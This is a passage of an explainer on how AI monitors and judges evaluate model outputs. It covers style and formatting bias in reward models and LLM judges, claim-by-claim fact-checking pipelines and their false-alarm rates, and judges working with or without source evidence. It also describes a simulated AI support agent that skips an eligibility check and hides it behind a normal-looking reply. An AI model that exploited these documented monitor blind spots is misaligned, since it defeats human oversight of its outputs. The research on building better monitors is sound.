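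The concise and detailed chat answers differ in content as well as presentation. The concise ones average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed ones at least 350, so the concise ones must leave things out. The difference is smaller for code, at about 500 tokens versus 630 to 660. A reader might reasonably want the omitted detail, but a monitor looking for errors should still prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one.

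### How far the gap has closed

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with 8 billion parameters that scores 93.5% on the hard split, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier model in the paper's comparison. The new model scores 97.6% on the easy split, so the gap between easy and hard is about 4 points, a tenth of the 2024 model's gap. Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as state of the art at resisting length and formatting bias.

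The researchers trained this series on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People labelled some of the pairs, and language models labelled many more using the human labels as examples. The human annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and have code run before judging it, which seems to have helped. In a smaller experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who followed the full procedure, with search engines, other tools and written guidance for each pair, raised it by 3.2 points.

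The base model matters as well as the data. Two models in the series have the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5% on the hard split and the one built on Qwen3 scored 70.1%. The 93.5% score came from a further version of the Llama model, which was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

Miao and colleagues trained small reward models on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs, and none scored above 44% on the hard split. Their new design raised one model's overall score from 58.0% to 59.8%, because gains on the easy and normal splits outweighed a drop from 34.7% to 21.1% on the hard split. A reward model's overall score can therefore improve while the model becomes more dependent on style.

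| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, on Qwen3 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best Llama version (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| AdaJudge, on Phi-3.5-mini (2026) | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% |
| AdaJudge, on Qwen3 8B (2026) | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, before debiasing (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
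| Wang and colleagues, after debiasing (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The last two rows show the results of attempts to remove the bias directly. Suppose, roughly, that the reward a model assigns is the sum of a content part and a style part. The style part adds to the content part on the easy split, works against it on the hard split, and cancels out on the normal split. Shrinking the style part should then raise the hard score, lower the easy score and leave the normal score unchanged.

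Wang and colleagues found almost exactly that. They measured how each training pair affected the reward model's errors on the three splits, reweighted the pairs, and trained again. The hard score rose by 14.2 points and the easy score fell by 14.0. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for older methods. *SteerRM* (2026) instead suppresses features that respond to formatting in an already trained model, which raised hard-split accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points in six reward models.

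Removing a reward model's bias toward style doesn't help it recognise more errors. On this rough account, the hard score can rise only as far as the normal score, which is about 70% for the model that Wang and colleagues used. The 93.5% model reached a higher hard score because it was also much better at telling right from wrong when the styles matched, scoring 96.9% compared with 74.7% for its 2024 predecessor.

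Some newer judges look for substance more deliberately. The judge in *RIGHTDIFF* lists the differences between two answers and sorts them into material and immaterial before deciding. Its larger version scored 76.1% overall on RM-Bench. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can use grading criteria, reference answers and tools such as a program that runs code. They report that it consistently outperformed ordinary LLM judges on tests of reward models.

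### Markdown against plain prose

RM-Bench mostly measures reward models. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five LLM judges with the content held fixed. The test used 50 questions, each with the same answer in Markdown and in plain prose, and showed every pair in both orders. The correct verdict was always a tie. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{judge picks Markdown}) - P(\text{judge picks prose}),$$

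which is 0 for a judge with no overall preference and 1 for a judge that picks Markdown every time. All five judges had a positive score, from +0.10 to +0.76. Position hardly mattered: when both answers were identical, no judge's preference for one slot exceeded 0.04.

Soumik also ran the judges on 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar. In each pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other has superficially appealing features.

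| Judge | Markdown bias | Picked Markdown in a 30-pair sample | Accuracy on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 73.4% |
| Two human annotators | – | 57% | – |

The two judges with the strongest preference for Markdown were also the most accurate on LLMBar, while GPT-4o, which had almost no preference, ranked fourth of the five. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, but a judge's preference between equally good answers is a poor predictor of how it behaves when one answer is worse.

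These results came from a minimal prompt that didn't ask the judges to ignore formatting. Asking them to reason step by step first lowered the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting still swayed the judges when a longer prompt also made them score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning. With that prompt, the bias was 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.

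A model that prefers one kind of style doesn't necessarily prefer another. When Soumik padded answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models favoured the padded versions, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the short ones. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Is good presentation part of quality?

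The judges might be right to prefer Markdown, because headings and lists make a technical answer easier to follow. Their preferences partly fit that explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked Markdown every time on mathematics questions, but their bias fell to +0.25 and zero, respectively, on creative writing. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers.

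The small human study in the table was meant to test this. Two people, one of them Soumik, each looked at the same 30 pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points either way, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is still far above the human rate. Two annotators provide only weak evidence about readers in general, but their choices count against the idea that Markdown was obviously better.

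Someone choosing a chatbot can sensibly care about both correctness and readability, but formatting doesn't affect whether a claim is true. On RM-Bench's hard split, where the wrong answer has the extra detail or formatting, most reward models did worse than when both answers had the same style. If formatting only helped a judge follow an answer, it should have made the errors easier to spot.

Polish could also be weak evidence of accuracy, because people who take care over their writing may also take care over their facts. It is less reliable evidence for language models, which produce polished text whether or not they have the facts right. Training can also make their output more convincing to people without making it more accurate.

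### Six hundred research ideas

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* combines all three comparisons in one benchmark, SciStyleBench. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. The three controls are the original, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric. Five versions change only the style, making the idea wordier, grander, more confident, more insistent on its novelty or more focused on applications. Three change the substance. The "hollow" version removes the supporting detail, the "flawed" version adds a logical weakness and the "enriched" version adds real information. The last four combine several of these changes.

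Judges score every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The benchmark then calculates three numbers.

The *style bias index* measures how far scores move when only the style changes. Its published formula compares both the styled version and the paraphrase with the plain version, but the plain version's score cancels out. What remains is the average gap between the styled version and the paraphrase:

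$$\text{SBI}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|J(\text{idea in style } p) - J(\text{paraphrase})\big|$$

The *substance recognition rate* is the share of pairs in which the version with more substance gets the higher score, as when a plain version outscores a hollow one. The *adversarial win rate* is the share of pairs in which a sound idea in plain wording outscores a weak one in persuasive wording.

Suppose a judge gives the plain version of an idea 6 points, a paraphrase 6, a grand version 7, a hollow version 5.5, and a hollow version with grand wording 6.5. The style bias for the grand wording is 7 − 6 = 1. The judge detects the difference in substance, since it scores the plain version above the hollow one. But it still picks the hollow version over the plain one when the hollow version has grand wording, because the wording adds a full point and the missing substance takes away only half a point.

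Four general-purpose judges had an average style bias of 0.566. They recognised the better substance in 50.4% of pairs, and the sounder plain idea won 55.4% of the time. Both percentages are somewhat further above chance than they look, because the benchmark counts ties as failures, so a judge that gave every idea the same score would get zero on both. Llama-3.1-8B, an older small model, also pulls the averages down, with scores of 2% and 1% when it had no literature to consult. The other three judges averaged about 62% and 70% across all settings.

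Style moved the scores for clarity most, by 1.185 points on average, which is partly fair because wording affects clarity. It also moved feasibility scores by 0.702 points, although describing an experiment in grander terms doesn't make it easier to carry out. The effects were large enough to change decisions, since almost 16% of the top 30 ideas changed when the researchers restyled the ideas and ranked them again.

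### Less bias without better judgement

Giving the judges relevant literature might be expected to shift their attention to substance. The researchers tried a fixed pool of papers from the idea's field and, separately, the 50 papers most relevant to each idea. In both cases the judges saw only titles and abstracts. Averages for the four general-purpose judges were:

| Literature supplied | Style bias index | Better substance recognised | Sound plain idea wins |
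|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 54% | 58% |
| Fixed pool for the field | 0.64 | 53% | 55% |
| Papers retrieved for the idea | 0.32 | 44% | 53% |

Giving the judges retrieved literature more than halved their style bias but made them worse at recognising substance. DeepSeek-V3.2's bias fell from 0.49 to 0.20, while its recognition rate fell from 76% to 40%. This is likely because its scores bunched together, which shrinks the score differences due to substance as well as those due to style. Abstracts can help a judge decide whether an idea is new but are unlikely to expose a gap in its logic, so this was a weak content check.

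OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned to review scientific papers, had a style bias of only 0.08 with the fixed pool, but its substance recognition rate and adversarial win rate were both zero. Like a monitor that passes every output, it was steady under rewording only because it gave everything much the same score.

The researchers had more success with a module that describes an idea's style for the judge. This small language model processes the idea first and outputs what kind of styling it has, how far the wording departs from neutral, and what the judge should avoid rewarding. To train it, they gave one copy of a judge an ideal description of the style and another copy the module's description. They then adjusted the module, leaving the judge unchanged, until the two copies scored ideas similarly.

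With the module, the four judges recognised the better substance in 75.9% of pairs, up from 50.4%, and the sound, plainly presented idea won 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%. Style bias fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501. So the module mostly helped the judges recognise substance, which is unexpected for a tool that describes style. The module may have learned to recognise the hollow and flawed versions from the way DeepSeek-V3 tends to write them. If so, it would help less with weak ideas from other sources.

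Simpler approaches did not work as well. Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the two figures only to 55.1% and 57.1%. Judges overcorrected when a large language model without special training described the style for them. The judge Qwen3.5-4B then chose the sound plain idea over the polished weak one every time, but its style bias doubled and its substance recognition rate fell from 80% to about 50%. It had probably started to penalise polish instead of ignoring it.

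## How does a monitor check claims against evidence, and how accurate is it?

A monitor can check an answer's claims one by one against evidence, which is one way to keep the answer's presentation from affecting its verdict. Such monitors are usually right when they accept a claim. But they reject many claims that the evidence supports, and most never detect what an answer leaves out.

### One answer, step by step

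Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie and gets this reply:

> Marie Curie was an inspiring scientist. Born in Warsaw in 1867, she shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre. Her second Nobel Prize, in 1911, was for medicine. She spent the evening of the announcement in her laboratory.

The standard fact-checking pipeline has six steps. A language model first splits the reply into atomic claims, each with one piece of information. It then rewrites the claims so each makes sense on its own. For example, "She spent the evening of the announcement in her laboratory" becomes "Marie Curie spent the evening that her 1911 Nobel Prize was announced in her laboratory." Next, it drops claims that evidence can't settle, such as the opinion that Curie was inspiring.

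For each remaining claim, the monitor searches a fixed collection or the web for evidence. It then tests whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that if the evidence is true, the claim must be too. A biography that says Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867 entails both claims about her birth.

| Claim about Marie Curie | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| She was born in 1867. | Supported |
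| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie. | Supported |
| She won a second Nobel Prize in 1911. | Supported |
| Her second Nobel Prize was for medicine. | Contradicted (it was for chemistry) |
| She spent the evening of the 1911 announcement in her laboratory. | No evidence found |

The last step combines the verdicts. A strict monitor flags the reply if any claim fails. Others calculate the reply's *factual precision*:

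$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{checked claims}}$$

Here that is 4/6, or 67%.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most current versions of the pipeline descend from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked biographies against Wikipedia. It split sentences into smaller claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checkers, at about $4 per biography, found that Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. An automated version then estimated models' average scores with an error of less than 2%. A monitor relies on individual verdicts, however, and these can be less accurate than the averages because mistakes on individual claims can cancel out.

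SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could check other subjects. It also added the step that rewrites vague references and one that discards irrelevant claims. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's scoring combined precision with a measure of recall so that very short answers would not get top marks.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both systems treated everything in a text as checkable. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim. It also split one statement about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of cases.

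### Where the steps go wrong

Splitting a claim can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a monitor reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it may check it against a source that includes the overseas departments and reject a true statement. If the monitor keeps the claim whole, one wrong detail, such as the year, makes the entire claim fail. TriQua stores the central claim and its qualifiers separately and marks which part is wrong. Its scores were somewhat closer to human scores than VeriScore's were, with an average error of 0.082 instead of 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1.

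A monitor can miss errors when it selects which claims to check. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared several pipelines on sentences that people had found to contain verifiable claims. With GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, VeriScore returned a verdict on only 74% of these sentences on average, while SAFE did so on 96%.

Evidence is harder to find in a large collection. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested one small model on 293 claims. Some came from FEVER, a dataset in which a claim's wording can give away the answer. The model first searched small sets of passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, then the full collections, which included about twenty million Wikipedia passages. With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan its searches or run follow-up ones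 did not recover the loss.

Checking some claims also requires several passages. To check that "the founder of Acme was born in France", a monitor might need one passage that names Mira as the founder, another that gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third that places Alder in France. The third passage shares almost no words with the claim, so a simple search could easily miss it.

But better searching fixes only the errors that searching causes. In the tests with tiny collections, 34 claims wrongly received the answer "not enough information", and the model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. It failed to commit to a verdict on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the program's consistency rules overturned it.

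One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found a sentence stating that the holiday honours them. It correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". Someone who saw only the final answer would probably have thought that the search had failed to find the evidence.

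More evidence can make a monitor worse. In one of the ElementCheck experiments, a monitor that used ten search results per sentence caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences, though it passed 95% of the supported ones. It caught 11% with twenty results and 9% with extracts from full web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra material was mostly noise. A second search aimed at whatever the first had left unresolved did help. It raised the share of unsupported sentences caught to 52%, though the share of supported ones passed fell to 89%.

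### Small errors add up

Checking each claim separately creates a problem for long answers. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of true claims and rejects an answer if any claim fails. If the errors are independent, an answer with $n$ claims, all true, escapes with probability

$$(1 - 0.05)^n.$$

For 20 claims this is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the monitor flags nearly two-thirds of the answers that are entirely correct.

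| True claims in the answer | Escapes if 1% of true claims are wrongly flagged | Escapes if 5% are |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

For 95% of correct 20-claim answers to escape, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 390.

A monitor's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. One missing web page, for instance, might cause several false alarms in the same answer. False alarms would then cluster in fewer answers, and more than 36% of correct answers would pass. A monitor could also require two failed claims before flagging an answer, which would raise the 36% to 74%, but it would then miss many answers with only one mistake. Even if it recognised every false claim, it would pass 38% of the 20-claim answers that contained exactly one.

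In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) applied the strict rule to passages of several sentences, so a passage passed only if all its claims did. The same small model split the passages into claims using two different prompts. On text from ChatGPT, FActScore's prompt produced 17.6 claims per passage and a balanced accuracy of 61.6%, while VeriScore's produced 5.8 claims per passage and a balanced accuracy of 73.7%.

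We would expect this if errors accumulate, although the prompts also differ in which claims they extract. On text from another system, PerplexityAI, the two prompts gave almost the same accuracy (71.4% and 71.0%), even though FActScore's prompt still produced four times as many claims. The number of claims is therefore only part of the explanation.

### What precision leaves out

Factual precision measures only the claims an answer contains. An answer about paracetamol that correctly describes its effects on pain and fever but omits the maximum dose has a precision of 100%. Deleting claims can also raise the score. The reply about Marie Curie would go from 67% to 100% if it said only that she was born in Warsaw.

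A true claim can also mislead through what it omits. The reply's claim that Curie shared the 1903 prize with her husband is correct, but it omits Henri Becquerel, who received half of the prize. A source that lists all three winners still supports the claim, so it passes an entailment test.

SAFE and VeriScore try to make up for this with a score called F1@K. If an answer has $S$ supported claims, its recall is $S/K$, up to a maximum of 1, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should have. F1@K is then the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

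$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right).$$

This penalises short answers, but it counts claims whether or not the reader needs them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model responded that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. Nearly all of that was true, so the answer received a factuality score of 0.93.

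GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, measures completeness more directly (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*). It has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as what a dish is and how to make it. Each question has a checklist of facts that a full answer should contain, about 15 on average. Language models drafted the checklists from web sources, and people corrected them. When a question has many acceptable answers, the checklist requires enough examples rather than particular ones.

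For each item, an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ as the numbers of items in those four groups, the score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}.$$

For example, an answer that meets six items, partly meets one, misses two and contradicts one scores 4.5/11, or 0.41. If it had left out the fact it contradicted, it would have scored 6.5/10, or 0.65. The benchmark calculates this score separately for essential, valuable and background facts, then weights the three results by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

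The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checklist items and contradicted only 4%, so a monitor that looked only for false claims would have overlooked most of the faults in its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer items (2.6%) but missed more (39%) and scored 53.1%. Some omissions came from failing to recognise the object in the picture. Gemini's score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object.

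Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped to draft the checklists and served as the main judge, which might have favoured it. The ranking was the same with Claude as the judge, but Gemini could still have benefited from helping to draft the checklists. Newer models may do better. The greater obstacle for a monitor is that ordinary users' questions don't come with checklists, so somebody would have to write and verify one for each question.

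### Claim by claim or all at once?

If a monitor has a reference answer, splitting the output into claims may not be worth the trouble. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways for a judge to use a reference answer. The judge could check each claim in the output against the reference, assess the output as a whole, check whether the output covered each claim in the reference, or check claims in both directions. Each method took a single call to the judge.

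Every test set had 400 answers, and half of them were exact copies of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other half were wrong, usually because they repeated a common misconception. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the other half were correct but incomplete, and the judge was supposed to call them only partially supported. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded:

| What the judge does | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Incomplete answers (ASQA) | Incomplete lists (QAMPARI) | Tokens per ASQA answer |
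|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the answer's claims | 97.5% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 570 |
| Assesses the answer as a whole | 97.0% | 85.0% | 99.3% | 493 |
| Checks coverage of the reference | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 631 |
| Checks in both directions | 98.0% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 852 |

All four methods caught misconceptions well. Checking the answer's claims did worst on incomplete answers because that method doesn't identify what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers this way, but 87% when it checked coverage of the reference. In a smaller test, Zhang explicitly told the judge to consider completeness, but checking the answer's claims still did worse than assessing the whole answer.

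The coverage check had an advantage, though, because the incomplete answers contained exactly half of the reference's facts. A reader might consider some of those answers good. For example, when asked when the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified, one incomplete answer gave the right date but omitted when the amendment was passed, which was also in the reference. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted cases like this, checking the answer's claims gave 54 correct verdicts, compared with 52 for the whole-answer method and 50 for the coverage check. The coverage check also marked most full answers written by language models as incomplete. A monitor that uses this check needs a reference containing only what the answer must include.

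### How often the verdicts are right

Monitors that have to find their own evidence are less accurate. In the ElementCheck comparison, Wang and colleagues had each system decide whether sentences were supported. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE averaged 53.5% balanced accuracy on the sentences it covered, barely better than chance, and VeriScore averaged 64.5% on those it covered. The best average for any combination of system and model was about 70%. SAFE also checked 94 claims per response on the main dataset, compared with VeriScore's 34.

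Amatya and colleagues checked which of VeriScore's verdicts were wrong. Without seeing the verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims using the search results and, for biographies, Wikipedia passages. Where their labels matched, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, meaning that the evidence supported about a third of the claims it had rejected.

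VeriScore accepted about 68% of the claims in one model's answers to general questions. If the audit's figures hold there, then out of every 100 claims it accepts 68, of which 66 are supported, and rejects 32, of which 11 are supported. It therefore wrongly rejects 11 of 77 supported claims, or about 15%. That is three times the rate in the 20-claim example, and at that rate only about 4% of such answers would avoid a false alarm. The estimate is rough because most of the audited claims came from biographies and the calculation excludes claims on which the annotators disagreed.

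The verdicts also depend on factors other than the answer. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered the precision of longer biographies by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported, presumably because an article leaves out most of what people have written about its subject.

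*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes a more realistic test of RealTiCheck, a system that checks news claims using language models and web search. The system reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict) of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Using only mainstream news as evidence improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

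Seven professional fact-checkers, hired for six days, then checked 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old. Claims this new are difficult because little evidence exists yet and it keeps changing. RealTiCheck accepted a claim when a large enough share of the evidence supported it. With that threshold set at 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between accepting too much and too little, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 reached 0.87.

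These are good results for such new claims, but they measure how well the system recognised supported claims and don't show how many unsupported ones it caught. The claims also came from the news rather than a language model, and there may be no coverage of details that a model invents.

### "Contradicted" and "no evidence found"

A monitor can reject a true claim because the evidence is inconclusive. To test VeriScore, Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from language models with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". A monitor that followed this rule perfectly would flag 45% of the claims, but the evidence would contradict only one in 16 of those it flagged.

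Language models can also confuse "refuted" with "insufficient" if nobody tells them the difference. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore instructs its judge to call a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. For example, evidence that a company opened in 1920 refutes a claim that it opened in 1850. If the evidence doesn't mention the date, the verdict has to be "insufficient". Without this rule, a judge tends to treat missing evidence as contradiction and labels too many claims false. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found a similar bias toward "refuted" on a set of real-world claims.

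Missing information counts as evidence when a source is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the list of titles, the answer is no when the list is complete, but unknown when it covers only the top 20 search results or the main track. The models tested often treated partial lists as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this mistake with the opposite one, where models refused to say no even though the list was complete.

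The same distinction applies to claims about Marie Curie. If the reply had contained a claim that she won a third Nobel Prize, a monitor could have refuted it with the official list of winners, because that list is complete. There is no complete record of how she spent her evenings, so a monitor can't refute a claim about them in the same way.

However, a monitor should not pass every claim for which a search finds nothing. If a model invents an event, there may be no evidence either way, because nobody has written an article denying it. For FActScore, Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Almost a quarter were claims that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true. For example, one claim gave an actress a role in a well-known film, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned it. Three other claims were marked unsupported by mistake, typically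 because the information was on a different page.

A monitor should therefore report "no evidence found" as a separate verdict. Before doing so, it should search again with a more specific query, since the second search in ElementCheck caught many more unsupported claims. If that fails, it should check whether the sources it searched would be expected to mention the claim. Developers can measure whether a monitor uses the verdict sensibly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counted "not enough information" as correct when the search had missed the relevant article, and as an error when the search had returned it.

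How a monitor handles a claim it can't resolve should depend on the harm the claim could do. For the claim about Curie's evening in the laboratory, the monitor only needs to note that no source confirms it. If the claim is a drug dose, the monitor should hold the answer back until someone qualified has checked it.

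## Which helps more, showing the monitor the evidence or using a stronger monitor?

Showing the monitor the evidence helps more when it can catch an error only by checking the output against something it wouldn't otherwise see, such as a source document or a patient's record. In one such test, a cheap judge with the source beat one without it that cost at least ten times as much. A stronger monitor helps more with claims about widely known facts, and it often makes better use of evidence too.

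### Errors that the output alone can't reveal

One question in *RAGTruth* (2024), the collection of answers in which people marked the hallucinations, asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A model retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed this answer to an LLM judge three times without the passages, and each time the judge found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, the judge flagged the answer because one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

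The answer is fluent and cautious, and it would have been correct if the passages had said nothing about cost. A monitor that sees only the answer has no way to know which is the case. Suppose it flags the answer with probability $p$. If the passages give a cost, its recall is $p$. If they don't, its specificity is $1-p$. Its balanced accuracy over the two cases is

$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

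which is chance, however capable the monitor is. A capable monitor might guess which case is more common and be right most of the time, but it still can't tell the two apart.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built many such cases from a simulated customer-support desk. In some of them, an AI agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, then sent the same reply as an agent that had checked. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty cases, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching sound cases just as often, so it was not telling them apart.

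### What the monitor already knows

The argument leaves out a second source of evidence, the monitor's own knowledge. A judge doesn't need a document to reject the claim that Zürich is in Austria. But knowing building prices wouldn't have settled the second-floor case, which depended on what the three passages contained.

When checking claims about the world, a stronger monitor working from memory can outperform weaker monitors given search results. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine datasets of short claims. Three small models had an average AUROC of 0.72 from memory and 0.78 with the top five search snippets, while GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 0.84 from memory alone. But on X-Fact, a set of claims in 25 languages, the small models with snippets scored about 0.73 and GPT-4.1 scored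 0.63.

Several of these datasets contain simple facts, such as which country a city is in, so they favour a model with a good memory. Memory is less useful for recent events, private documents and unusual methods. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a judge without outside evidence may penalise a valid approach because it is unfamiliar, and recommends judges that can look for missing evidence.

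### Three judges, with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues compared how much it helps to show a judge the evidence with how much it helps to use a better judge. They used seven public datasets, covering question answering, dialogue, summarisation, translation, claim verification, instruction following and arithmetic. On each dataset, they ran the same judge *blind*, without the material that the output had to respect, and *informed*, with that material, keeping everything else the same.

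They also varied the judge on two of the datasets, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash per input token and 10 times as much per output token.

On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Showing them the document therefore raised accuracy by about 0.2, while the gap between the best and worst judges without it was 0.022. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest judge, scored 0.795 with the document, so the more expensive judges did no better on this test.

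The other test used 300 RAGTruth answers. The judges had to quote the faulty text, and the dataset's own scoring rule compared their quotes with the annotators' marks:

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The most expensive judge without the source did worse than the cheapest judge with it. But Opus's lead over Gemini grew from 0.024 without the source to 0.140 with it. On this harder task, a stronger judge was worth using, but only when it could compare the answer with the source.

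The source didn't help everywhere. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, it raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852. Accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, perhaps because the judge couldn't find the relevant passage in so much text. For translations from English, showing the judge the English sentence lowered its recall by 7 points in German and 11 in Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge started checking whether the meaning carried over and paid less attention to other errors.

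These results call for caution because all three authors work for a company, Hosho, and three judges are too few to establish a ceiling on what a blind judge can do. The authors wrote down 83 predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the result, and only 32 met the numerical threshold the authors had set. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify the dates.

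Many of the failed predictions came from the theory behind the study, which borrows from cybernetics and information theory. For example, measures of uncertainty about a question's answer didn't predict how much the source would help. Predictions that informed judges would beat blind ones mostly held, and the two comparisons above relied on published labels and scoring rules. The advantage of informed judges is therefore much better supported than the theory.

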